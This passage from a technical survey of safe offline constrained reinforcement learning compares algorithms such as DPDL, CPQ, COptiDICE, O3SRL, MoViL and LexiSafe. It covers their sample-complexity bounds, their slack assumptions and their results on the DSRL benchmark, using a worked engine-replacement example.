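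A cutoff is cruder than a penalty, however. Penalties shrink as the log grows, but ψ stays fixed at the value the user chose. Under the first engine log, the constrained optimum has a density ratio of 2.84, so it remains a candidate with ψ = 3 but is excluded with ψ = 2. The best remaining policy then replaces 24% of high-mileage engines instead of 41% and earns 4.31 instead of 4.67, no matter how many records the log contains. A penalty also gives each policy its own lower bound, which is tight for well-covered policies, while the cutoff gives all candidates roughly the same margin of error.

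### A stricter limit

Using the same margin of error for every policy is enough for the costs. DPDL replaces each limit b with b − κ, where κ = 5σε and ε is the target reward shortfall. Buckman and colleagues' objection to constant penalties on reward does not apply to costs, because adding the same amount to every policy's cost changes which policies meet a fixed limit.

The mixing argument from the previous section bounds the return lost to the margin. Giving a strictly safe policy a weight of κ/ζ reduces the expected cost by at least κ. With rewards between 0 and 1, this lowers the return by at most κ/ζ · 1/(1−γ) = κ/σ, or 5ε. In the engine problem, σ = 0.2, so ε = 0.1 gives κ = 0.1. The limit falls from 2 to 1.9, and the best return falls by 0.06, well under the worst case of 0.5.

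### Learning from one record at a time

DPDL does not build a transition model. It uses part of the log to estimate μ from the share of records at each pair, with a small minimum value for rare or missing pairs. Then it searches for occupancies x(s,a), with a multiplier v(s) for the flow constraint at each state and a multiplier λ_i for each cost limit. Each round takes one new record (s, a, r, c, s') and a starting state s_0, and computes the ratio w = x(s,a)/μ̂(s,a). The excess cost of the record is g_i = c_i − (1−γ)(b_i − κ), its cost minus the per-step allowance. The algorithm then makes three small changes:

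1. It raises v(s) in proportion to w, lowers v(s') in proportion to γw, and lowers v(s_0) by a fixed step. If x puts more weight on a state than arrives there, v rises and makes acting in that state less attractive.
2. It multiplies each λ_i by the exponential of a small step times w·g_i, so expensive records raise the price. If the multipliers add up to more than 8/σ, it scales them down.
3. It multiplies x(s,a) by the exponential of a small step times [r − Σ_i λ_i g_i + γv(s') − v(s)]/μ̂(s,a), then moves x back into the permitted set if necessary.

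After the last round, the algorithm averages x over all rounds and sets π(a|s) in proportion to the averaged x(s,a). This produces a single randomised policy, so every engine follows the same rule, unlike with PEDI's mixture.

The cap of 8/σ on the penalty weight and the margin κ together prevent violations. Suppose the output exceeds the stricter limit by e. For ε ≤ 1/(10(1−γ)), the stricter limit leaves at least half of the original slack. Since rewards in this paper lie between −1 and 1, exceeding that limit by e can then increase reward by at most 4e/σ, while the largest penalty weight gives a penalty of 8e/σ. With enough rounds, the solution is within ε/2 of the game's optimum, so e is at most about σε/8. This is far below κ = 5σε, and the rest of the margin covers the errors in μ̂ and in the flow constraint.

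### Upper and lower bounds

With ψ of the same order as C*, DPDL finds a policy that meets every limit and has a shortfall of order ε from about

kC* / (σ²(1−γ)⁴ε²)

records, ignoring logarithms. According to Chen and colleagues, PEDI's requirement may grow with the square of C*. Their lower bound for any algorithm is of order

kC* / ((1−γ)³ε²)

For a problem with 100 states, 10 actions, 5 constraints, C* = 4, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, k is 105 and the two formulas give 1.7 billion and 1.7 million records. The second figure, the lower bound, is close to the 1.6 million given by the optimal rate without constraints. The lower bound assumes at least eight constraints, and using eight would raise the results of both formulas by 3%.

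The paper describes DPDL as near-optimal up to a factor of 1/(1−γ), but this treats σ as a constant. In the example, 1/(1−γ) accounts for a factor of 10 and 1/σ² for the remaining factor of 100. The condition for estimating μ accurately also includes a constant factor of 512 × 100², which raises the requirement for this first step to about 10¹⁷ records at 95% confidence.

These figures assume independent records. Chen and colleagues also analyse a log of one long trajectory. The number of records required is then multiplied by the square of the mixing time, so a mixing time of 10 steps requires 100 times as many records. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps until the process's state no longer depends on where it started.

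### Why the number of constraints matters

Both bounds increase with k, so they grow with the number of constraints until S+I reaches SA. With 100 states and 10 actions, going from one constraint to five raises k from 101 to 105, and k cannot exceed 1,000.

The hard problem used to prove the lower bound shows where this growth comes from. It consists of S copies of a small decision with 2K+1 actions. The default action e has reward 0, and the others form K pairs, a_i and b_i. Action b_i always has reward −1/2, while a_i has reward either 1 or −1, and the learner has to find out which from the log. The constraints cap the probability of b_i at 1/(4K) and require a_i to be no more likely than b_i.

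If a_i is good, the best policy takes a_i and b_i with probability 1/(4K) each, since together they gain half a unit. Without the constraints, the learner would only need to find one good a_i in each copy and take it every time. The caps force the best policy to spread its choices over all the good pairs, so the learner has to classify all SK pairs. There are 2SK constraints, so the number of pairs to classify grows with I. The log's records are spread over the same pairs, which leaves few for each. If the unit is small enough, the learner misclassifies a substantial share of the pairs.

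More precisely, for every algorithm there is a problem on which either the expected suboptimality is at least of the stated order or the expected total violation exceeds a fixed constant. The bound therefore also applies to learners that are allowed small violations, which helps explain why σ does not appear in it.

### When C* is unknown

Choosing ψ too small affects safety as well as reward. If ψ is below C*, the guarantee allows a violation as large as the reward lost by restricting the search. In the engine example with ψ = 2, this is 0.36. This is probably because the multipliers can no longer enforce the flow constraint under a tight restriction. The averaged x may then not be the occupancy measure of any policy, and the policy computed from it can have a higher cost than the one calculated from x.

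Chen and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive version that starts with a small ψ and doubles it. After each run, it checks that x nearly satisfies the flow constraint and that the policy is safe. If either check fails, ψ must be below C*. The algorithm stops when two runs in a row pass both checks and the second improves the return by no more than a multiple of ε.

With exact estimates, the engine problem would go as follows:

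| ψ | Best return within the restriction and the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 4.31 |
| 4 | 4.67 |
| 8 | 4.67 |

The algorithm stops at ψ = 8, since the last doubling gained nothing. In general, it stops before ψ exceeds 4C*.

Stopping after one small improvement is justified because the best return is a concave function of ψ. Averaging an occupancy measure permitted at one value of ψ with one permitted at a higher value gives a measure permitted at the midpoint, so the gain per unit of ψ never rises as ψ grows. If doubling the value to ψ gains at most about ε, raising it further to C* could gain at most about (C*/ψ)ε more. The algorithm may therefore stop early with a loss several times larger than ε, but not if ε is small enough.

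### Why zero violation needs slack

DPDL needs σ as an input, and Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do without slack altogether. For every algorithm there is a problem with one constraint, no slack and good coverage of the optimal policy on which the expected violation from n records is at least of order

√(SC*/((1−γ)³n))

or 1/(1−γ) if that is smaller. More data reduces the violation but cannot guarantee that it is zero.

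Suppose, for example, that a learner makes a single decision with a limit of 0.50 on expected cost. It knows that one of two arms costs 0.50 on average and the other 0.55, but not which is which. With 100 pulls of each arm, the learner picks the wrong one about 24% of the time, as in the example for PEVI's lower bound, so the expected violation is about 0.012. Randomising between the arms is certain to break the limit. A larger log would distinguish these two arms, but for any log size there is another problem with a gap too small to detect reliably.

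If the example also has a third arm with a cost of 0.40, the learner can choose it a third of the time and either of the others the rest of the time. The expected cost is then at most 0.50, even if the learner picks the wrong one. This works only if the learner can tell from the log that the third arm has a low cost. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the slack exists among the policies whose density ratios satisfy the two conditions with ψ = C*, which means the log has to cover a strictly safe policy as well as the optimal one.

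This extra assumption rules out logs such as the earlier one that contains only the optimal arm, where C* = 1. It also makes σ the slack of the safest covered policy, which may be much smaller than the slack of the safest policy overall. A user could presumably admit a safer policy by raising ψ, but would then need proportionally more data.

The engine log easily satisfies the assumption because it covers the policy of never replacing. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a cautious treatment that doctors had given often enough to know its toxicity well.

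### What exact feasibility costs

Theorists better understand how much data zero violation requires when the learner can sample freely. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) assumes a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. It distinguishes relaxed feasibility, where the policy may exceed the constraint limit by up to ε, from strict feasibility, where the policy may not exceed the limit.

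The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from an equal number of samples for each state-action pair, then solves the estimated problem with a primal-dual method and a modified cost limit. For relaxed feasibility, it loosens the limit by 3ε/8, so the optimal policy remains feasible in the estimated problem even if its cost is somewhat overestimated. Loosening the limit also creates slack of order ε, which bounds the optimal Lagrange multiplier. About SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples are enough, the same number as for the unconstrained problem.

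For strict feasibility, the algorithm tightens the limit instead and needs about SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for discount factors close to 1 and small ε. Strict feasibility requires this much data because small errors in estimated cost can cause large losses in reward. In the two-arm bandit from the previous section, λ* is 3, so a learner that overestimates the cost of every policy by 0.01 loses 0.03 in reward. In general, λ* can be as large as 1/σ. Keeping the loss below ε then requires estimating costs to within σε, which takes 1/σ² times as much data as estimating them to within ε.

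The same ratio appears in later papers on other settings. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, consider long-run average reward without discounting. Their bounds contain τ, the sum of two measures of how slowly a policy settles down: how much the starting state can affect the total reward, and how long the process takes to reach the states it will keep visiting. In the table, σ is always the slack as a fraction of the largest possible cost.

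| Setting | Violation up to ε | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, discounted (Vaswani and colleagues) | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SA/(σ²(1−γ)³ε²) |
| Simulator, average reward (Wei and colleagues) | SAτ/ε² | SAτ/(σ²ε²) |
| Online episodes (*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*) | SAH³/ε² | SAH³/(σ²ε²) |
| Log (DPDL) | – | kC*/(σ²(1−γ)⁴ε²) |

In the first three rows, requiring zero violation multiplies the data needed by 1/σ², which is 100 for σ = 0.1 and 10,000 for σ = 0.01. The average-reward result has the most conditions. Wei and colleagues assume known bounds on both parts of τ and a condition on the variance of values, and part of their lower bound applies only to algorithms that sample every pair equally often.

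The online algorithm reaches its rate by a different route. It deliberately underestimates costs to encourage exploration, and then lowers the limit to compensate.

The simulator's lower bound also limits offline methods, because a simulator can generate a log in which all pairs are equally common. An offline method that achieved zero violation on such a log with fewer records than the bound allows would contradict the bound. The factor 1/σ² is therefore unavoidable for at least some logs. In the example with 100 states, this suggests that the true requirement is closer to DPDL's 1.7 billion records than to the lower bound of 1.7 million, although this argument does not prove that 1/σ² must multiply kC* in particular.

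*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the slack for several constraints as the largest margin by which a single policy can satisfy all of them at once. This can be much smaller than the slack of each constraint alone. Suppose one arm has a cost of 1 under the first constraint and 0 under the second, another arm has the reverse, and both limits are 0.6. Each constraint alone has a slack of 0.6, but the best policy for both chooses each arm half the time and has a slack of only 0.1. By the 1/σ² rule, zero violation then requires 36 times as many samples as it would with a slack of 0.6. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) applies the distinction between relaxed and strict feasibility to problems with linear features.

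### Doing no worse than the baseline

A learner can avoid most of these assumptions by aiming only to improve on the policy that produced the log. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extend the SPIBB approach to several objectives, where a cost counts as a negative reward. The user supplies the baseline policy π_b and a weight for each objective. The algorithm maximises the weighted sum, subject to two conditions in every state:

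- Σ_a e(s,a)·|π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ η, where e(s,a) bounds the error of the estimated model and η is a budget chosen by the user
- for each objective, the new action probabilities have an average advantage over the baseline of at least zero in the estimated model

The first condition allows large changes only where the log has plenty of data. The second prevents the algorithm from increasing reward by incurring extra cost. With one objective, the second condition would be redundant, because maximising that objective already ensures it. The algorithm solves a small linear program for each state.

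With high probability, the new policy's value on each objective is then at most ηv_max/(1−γ) below the baseline's, where v_max is the largest possible value. The guarantee of no loss therefore holds only up to this margin, and a small margin can limit the algorithm to very small changes. With γ = 0.9 and v_max = 10, limiting the loss to 0.5 requires η = 0.005. If e(s,a) is 0.05 for each of two actions, the policy can shift only 5 percentage points of probability from one to the other.

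The multi-objective SPIBB guarantee contains no density ratio. Satija and colleagues criticise the full-coverage coefficient in Le and colleagues' bounds because users cannot realistically estimate it and it may be infinite. DPDL's C* is a much weaker requirement, but users cannot compute it either. In multi-objective SPIBB, the baseline serves as the covered safe policy. If the baseline's expected cost is below the limit by more than the margin, the new policy is also safe.

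Like SPIBB, the method has no guarantee relative to the best policy. The engine's behaviour policy has a cost of 0.70 and a return of 3.88, the highest possible at that cost. Increasing the return would require more replacements, so apart from the small margin, the method has to leave the policy as it is, with a return well below the constrained optimum's 4.67.

Satija and colleagues note that their approach could also enforce a fixed limit. The algorithm would accept a new policy if the baseline's value plus the estimated improvement, minus an error term, met the limit. Otherwise, it would report that it found no solution. For the engine, this would permit more replacements. It would also allow a baseline that breaks the limit, provided the log contained enough evidence of a large enough improvement.

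## Safe offline algorithms in practice and what their guarantees assume (2021–2026)

PEDI's error bounds and DPDL's density ratios are impractical to compute for neural networks, so practical methods since 2021 have used rougher forms of pessimism about cost. Researchers evaluate these methods mainly in simulators. Several come with theorems, but the theorems often apply to a different algorithm or policy from the one in the experiments.

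### Treating unfamiliar actions as costly

Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it often works poorly to train separate critics (networks that estimate Q-functions) for reward and cost while keeping the policy close to the behaviour policy. If the log mixes safe and unsafe behaviour, a policy that resembles the mixture may break the cost limit. Deleting the unsafe records avoids that, but those records often contain the highest rewards.

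Their algorithm, constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ), treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. It repeats three steps:

1. Fit the cost critic Q_c to the log, with an extra term that raises Q_c for actions unlike those in the log. A generative model of the logged actions decides which ones these are.
2. Fit the reward critic Q_r, but count the value of the next action as zero if its Q_c is above the limit b.
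3. Adjust the policy to increase the average Q_r of its actions, again counting an action as zero if its Q_c is above b.

CPQ uses a generative model to decide which actions to accept, which resembles the density threshold in MBS-QI more than the penalty in PEVI. It treats two accepted actions alike even if one has ten records and the other ten thousand, so it has no protection against a cost estimate that is low by chance.

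Xu and colleagues prove that step 1 can push every flagged action above the limit b. In a finite problem with exact updates, the step adds at least (α/2)·ν(a|s)/β(a|s) to the cost value, where α is the weight of the extra term, ν is the distribution of flagged actions and β is the behaviour policy. If each flagged action is at most ε times as likely under β as under ν, then α = 2εb is enough. The published condition on α is different, and its proof treats a matrix with negative entries as non-negative. The formula is infinite for an action that never appears in the log, but how far a network's estimate rises for such an action depends on the network and its training.

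A second theorem states that the policy's estimated cost is within the limit from every logged state. The proof relies on step 3 preferring actions that pass the test, so it fails in a state where no action passes. If the policy in the engine example always replaces at high mileage, every action in either state has an expected cost between 3.10 and 3.79, above the limit of 2. All of them therefore count as zero, and step 3 gives the policy no reason to replace less often.

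CPQ can also be too strict because it applies the cost limit from every state, while a CMDP applies it only from the start. Under the best constrained policy for the engine, replacing at high mileage has an expected cost of 1 + 0.9 × 2.00 = 2.80. CPQ would reject this action, although that policy takes it 41% of the time.

In the experiments, three simulated robots had to move while limiting the torque on their joints. Half of each dataset came from a safe policy with low rewards and half from an unsafe policy with high rewards. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than two methods that used a Lagrange multiplier and stayed close to the logged data. Le and colleagues' method diverged on all three robots. CPQ's cost was sometimes well below the limit, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the generative model mistakenly flagging ordinary actions.

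Later methods have kept the idea but changed how they decide what is unsafe. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) raises the cost estimate and lowers the reward estimate for actions that a classifier marks as unsafe or unfamiliar. The classifier learns from the largest discounted cost that occurs later in each logged trajectory. This catches danger several steps ahead, but the labels depend on what the behaviour policy did next, so a state from which a poor driver crashed is labelled unsafe even if a better driver could have stopped.

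### An upper bound on cost from reweighted records

COptiDICE (Lee et al., 2022) is closer to the theory. Like PRO-RL, it solves a regularised linear program for density ratios w(s,a). It then requires an upper bound on the policy's cost, rather than the estimated cost, to be within the limit.

COptiDICE computes an upper bound on a policy's cost by reweighting the logged records to make the estimated cost as high as possible, while keeping the weights' KL divergence from equal weights at or below some ε. For small ε, the bound exceeds the equal-weight estimate by about √(2ε) times the standard deviation of the records' contributions. If that standard deviation is 0.5 and ε = 0.005, the margin is about 0.05. If ε is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of records, the margin shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as an ordinary confidence bound.

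The bound accounts for sampling error but assumes w is correct. If a network estimates w badly, the weighted average may not equal the cost of any policy, and reweighting the records cannot correct that.

### The DSRL benchmark

Most comparisons use DSRL, a collection of datasets that Zuxin Liu and colleagues released in 2023. Its tasks come from three simulators. In Safety Gymnasium, robots must run below a speed limit or reach goals while avoiding hazards. In Bullet Safety Gym, robots run between two boundaries or follow a circle without leaving a safe region. MetaDrive simulates driving. The datasets contain both safe and unsafe trajectories.

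DSRL reports two scores for a policy π. The normalised reward is

(R_π − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

where R_π is the average total reward per episode, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns for the task. The normalised cost is the average total cost per episode divided by the limit, so a policy is within the limit if it scores at most 1. Neither total is discounted.

Three recent papers compare methods on different selections of these tasks. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses cost limits of 20 for speed tasks and 25 for navigation tasks. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) sets a strict limit of 5. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows the benchmark's protocol on 12 tasks. The table gives the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit. BC-Safe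 imitates the logged trajectories that met the limit. CDT is a transformer that generates actions for a requested return and cost, and FISOR is a method for constraints that must hold at every state.

| Method | Haroon and Fleming, 15 tasks | Chemingui and colleagues, 8 tasks | Yang and colleagues, 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 12 | 1 | 9 |
| CPQ | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| COptiDICE | 2 | 1 | 4 |
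| CDT | 5 | 2 | – |
| FISOR | – | 6 | 12 |
| Certified safety curation | 12 | – | – |
| O3SRL | – | 8 | – |
| LexiSafe | – | – | 12 |

Each paper's own method, shown in the last three rows, has the best or joint best count in its comparison. The tasks and limits differ too much to compare numbers across columns, but CPQ and COptiDICE often exceeded the limit, and imitating the safe trajectories worked better than either in two of the three comparisons. Yang and colleagues attribute COptiDICE's poor results to inaccurate density ratios.

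A policy can also stay within the limit while earning little or no reward. At the limit of 5, three of CPQ's five successes have normalised rewards of 0.03, 0.00 and −0.21.

DPDL avoids violations by aiming for a stricter limit, but this may not work if changing the limit hardly changes the policy's behavior. Haroon and Fleming gave CDT cost targets as low as a fifth of the true limit. Even with the safest target for each task, CDT met the limit on only seven of the 15 tasks. It exceeded the limit at every target on the eight tasks that involved reaching goals or pressing buttons.

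### A limit on expected cost

O3SRL, by Chemingui and colleagues, is a primal-dual algorithm that can use any offline method for the policy step. It replaces each logged reward with r − λ(c − (1−γ)b) and improves the policy for this new reward. A bandit algorithm then chooses the next λ from a short list, favouring values that have given a low Lagrangian. The main experiments use five values of λ between 0 and 5, with ten gradient steps between choices.

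O3SRL was the only method within the limit of 5 on all eight tasks. Its average normalised reward, calculated from the published scores, was 0.51, compared with 0.37 for FISOR and 0.43 for a method that switches between pretrained policies. Those two methods were each within the limit on six tasks. O3SRL also achieved higher reward under looser limits. On BallRun, in which a ball-shaped robot runs between boundaries, raising the limit from 5 to 40 increased its reward from 0.25 to 0.53.

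One of the eight successes, on DroneRun, is doubtful. Its normalised cost over three training runs had a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.18. Because costs are non-negative, this is possible only if two of the trained policies had costs of almost zero and the third had a cost of about 2.04, roughly twice the limit. A user who trains only one policy could therefore get one that violates the limit.

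The theorem for O3SRL applies to the average of the policies from all T rounds. With K values of the multiplier λ, this average is within the order of the offline method's error plus √(K/T) + 1/K of the equilibrium between the policy and λ. The experiments return the last policy instead, because storing all of them would take too much memory.

This difference can decide whether the result is safe. In the engine problem, the average policy can meet the limit of 2, while the last policy has a cost of either 0 or 3.10 if each round optimises fully. Taking only a few gradient steps per round probably makes jumps between these two costs less likely, but the theorem does not cover that version.

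Chemingui and colleagues argue that λ can be restricted to any bounded range, but the theorem requires that range to include the optimal multiplier, as PEDI's does. The theorem also measures the offline method's error against the best policy for each λ, so the log has to cover all of these policies, not just the constrained optimum.

### Constraints that must hold at every state

A car can stay within a limit on expected cost and still crash occasionally. The alternative is to require that no violation ever happens. The car must then also avoid states where a violation has not happened yet but is inevitable, such as travelling too fast to stop before a wall.

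The states from which some policy can avoid violations for ever form the viability kernel. To construct it, let K_0 be the set of states with no violation, and define

K_{k+1} = the states in K_k from which some action leads back into K_k with probability 1

K_k then contains the states from which the agent can avoid violations for at least k steps. Under mild continuity conditions, these sets shrink to the viability kernel as k grows. Because the kernel requires avoiding violations with probability 1, it is empty if every action carries even a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation.

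*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) estimates these sets from a log. Its method, MoViL, labels a logged transition 1 if it had no violation and its next state is in the previous set. A network predicts the average label at each state, and the state stays in the set if the prediction is at least some threshold p_min. A state also stays if its logged trajectory remains safe for another k steps. A second network then learns to assess individual actions. At deployment, an imitation policy proposes an action. If the action fails the assessment, MoViL chooses among other candidates by their estimated cost.

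The guarantee needs less coverage than guarantees that involve every policy. It concerns a set of safe states where, at each state, the behaviour policy has probability at least α of staying in the set without a violation. If the network overestimates by at most ε₊ and underestimates by at most ε₋, then for any p_min above ε₊ and up to α − ε₋, the learned set contains all these states and no state from which a violation is inevitable.

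For example, if α = 5% and both errors are at most 2%, p_min can be any value above 2% and up to 3%. With α = 3%, no threshold is certain to work. The data need to include only one safe way to act from each state, even if most logged actions there are unsafe. But the error limits have to hold at every state still in the set, which is hard to check when a neural network is used. The theorem also assumes deterministic transitions.

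Wang and Zhang report that MoViL kept its average cost within the limit on all 17 tasks they took from Bullet Safety Gym and MetaDrive, with the lowest average cost of the methods compared. Staying within the limit on average is a weaker property than the one MoViL is designed to achieve, since the average can be within the limit even when some violations occur.

FISOR's results suggest how much the stricter aim can reduce reward. On Yang and colleagues' 12 tasks, FISOR and LexiSafe were both always within the limit, but FISOR's average normalised reward was 0.42, compared with 0.69 for LexiSafe.

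### What LexiSafe's violation bound covers

LexiSafe trains one network first to minimise cost and then to maximise reward, with a multiplier on cost. In both phases, the network learns to imitate the logged actions, with more weight on those that look better than average for the current goal. A version for several costs handles them in order of priority, for example crashes before speeding.

Let n be the number of records, D the number of network parameters and L the number of layers. Ignoring logarithms, the theorem for a single cost bounds the violation by a constant times

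√(C·D·L/n) / (1−γ)²

Here C must bound the density ratio of every policy considered, which amounts to assuming full coverage. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.995, a three-layer network with 16,000 parameters and C = 1, the bound would require about 77 trillion records, ignoring constant factors, to limit the violation to 1.

The theorem's assumptions seem too weak for its conclusion. They include realizability and full coverage but not Bellman completeness, and Foster and colleagues showed that these two conditions are not enough in general. The proof appears to fail where it bounds the largest error at any state-action pair by √C times the root-mean-square error over the logged data. Full coverage justifies this bound for a policy's average error but not for the largest error. An error of 1 at a pair with one millionth of the data adds only 0.001 to the root mean square.

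Even if the violation bound were correct, it would apply only to the policy from the cost-minimising phase. The user deploys the policy from the reward phase, and Yang and colleagues bound that policy's suboptimality but not its constraint violation. Their sample-complexity theorem combines the two bounds as if they described a single policy.

The multiplier in the reward phase is supposed to prevent the cost from rising again. As described, its updates use costs or critic values from batches of logged data, and the critics never evaluate the current policy's actions, so the multiplier cannot respond when the policy's cost rises. LexiSafe's good results on all 12 tasks may come more from staying close to the logged actions than from the multiplier, but the experiments do not separate the two effects.

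### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming give a guarantee about the data instead of the policy. Their procedure, certified safety curation, does not need a cost for each record. Someone compares pairs of short clips and says which is safer, and a network learns a value for each state from these comparisons. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Score each trajectory by the average value of its states.
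2. Draw 200 trajectories at random and ask whether each one exceeded the cost limit.
3. Test whether at most a share α of the highest-scoring trajectories is unsafe, starting with the top 15% and moving to larger selections. Stop at the first selection that fails, and keep the last one that passed.
4. Train a policy to imitate the selected trajectories.

The probability of certifying a selection that is more than α unsafe is at most δ. The main experiments use α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1. The guarantee assumes only that the 200 trajectories are a uniform random sample and that their labels are correct, so it holds regardless of the quality of the scores or the form of the costs.

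Suppose a log has 1,000 trajectories, so the first test covers the best 150, and 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories are among them. The selection misses the target if at least 38 of the 150 are unsafe. With exactly 38, the chance of finding at most 4 unsafe trajectories among the 30 is 6.8%, and the chance of finding at most 5 is 16.2%. The selection therefore passes if the sample contains at most 4. A selection that is 10% unsafe would pass about 85% of the time, and one that is 20% unsafe about 23% of the time.

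If no selection passes, the procedure reports this and returns a cautious selection without a certificate. It issued certificates on only four of the 15 tasks. δ limits the chance that the procedure certifies a bad selection, but a certificate that has been issued can be wrong with probability greater than δ. In repeated trials on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the procedure issued a certificate less than 1% of the time, and every one was wrong.

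The certificate does not apply to the learned policy. It depends on how many trajectories are unsafe, but not on how unsafe they are. If three quarters of the selected trajectories have zero cost and a quarter have a cost of 200, a policy that imitates them perfectly has an average cost of 50, well above a limit of 20. If the imitation is imperfect, small mistakes can also lead the policy into states that the selected trajectories do not contain.

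Both the procedure and BC-Safe exceeded the cost limit of 20 on a swimming robot task. The procedure's selection for this task had no certificate, but only 14.5% of it was unsafe, well within the target. The policy learned from it still had an average cost of 58.9. BC-Safe's policy had a cost of 37, even though its training data contained no unsafe trajectories.

Cleaner data do help in practice. CDT's cost exceeded the limit by nearly 50% on two navigation tasks when it trained on the full logs. Haroon and Fleming retrained it on the data selected for the four certified tasks, and all 36 runs stayed within the limit. They also show how to certify a policy directly, by running it and computing a confidence bound on its average cost. This succeeded in every training run on ten of the 15 tasks, but it requires deploying the policy, which offline learning is meant to avoid. All the comparisons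 and labels came from the benchmark's cost function, so the procedure has not been tested with human judgements.

### Logs with few or no violations

Real logs often contain very few violations because the people who produced them were careful. A cost critic trained on a log with no costs can fit it perfectly by predicting zero everywhere, including for actions nobody has tried. Similarly, if no logged transition has a violation, all of MoViL's labels are 1, and its networks can learn to approve every action.

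Such a log is nevertheless good evidence about the policies it covers. A policy's expected cost is at most its density ratio times the behaviour policy's:

J_c(π) ≤ C^π · J_c(π_b)

If n independent records show no cost, the average cost per record is below 3/n with 95% confidence, so J_c(π) is at most 3C^π/((1−γ)n). With 100,000 records, γ = 0.9 and C^π = 4.41, this bound is about 0.0013. It can be computed without a cost critic, but it is infinite for a policy that takes actions missing from the log. The learner therefore needs pessimism about unfamiliar actions, as in CPQ, or some other way to keep the policy within the data.

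Many methods do this by penalising the KL divergence from the behaviour policy. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, prove that if the KL divergence in each state is at most ε in both directions, the new policy's cost exceeds the behaviour policy's by at most

(c_max + γA)·√(2ε) / (1−γ)²

where c_max is the largest cost of one step and A measures how much the behaviour policy's actions differ in cost from the new policy's. With γ = 0.9, c_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is at least 14, although no policy can cost more than 10. Guaranteeing an increase of at most 1 would require ε to be 0.00005 or less. Their convergence theorem covers finite problems and drops the KL penalty that the practical algorithm uses.

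*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows that pessimism can keep a policy near safe data even when the rewards are wrong. On many benchmark datasets, standard offline algorithms learned good and safe policies after the experimenters set every reward to zero or reversed its sign. Such rewards would not steer an online learner toward good behavior.

The explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. If the penalty for leaving the data outweighs any possible reward, the algorithm selects policies that stay within the data for a long time. In many of the datasets, longer trajectories show better behaviour. For example, when an episode ends if the robot falls over, a policy that stays within the data for a long time also keeps the robot upright. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the data, every reward function in a given class leads to a nearly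 optimal and safe policy.

Without such conditions, a policy that stays within the data can still exceed the cost limit. The first engine log has an average cost of 0.70, well below the limit of 2, but a policy that stays within the logged data can replace every high-mileage engine, at a cost of 4.41 × 0.70 = 3.10. The learner may choose that policy if the rewards are wrong, or if they are right but there is no constraint. The cost is guaranteed to stay within the limit only if the density ratio is at most 2.84.

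DSRL's logs are harder to learn a safe policy from, because many of their trajectories are unsafe. When Haroon and Fleming trained a policy to imitate everything in the log, it stayed within the limit on only two of the 15 tasks.
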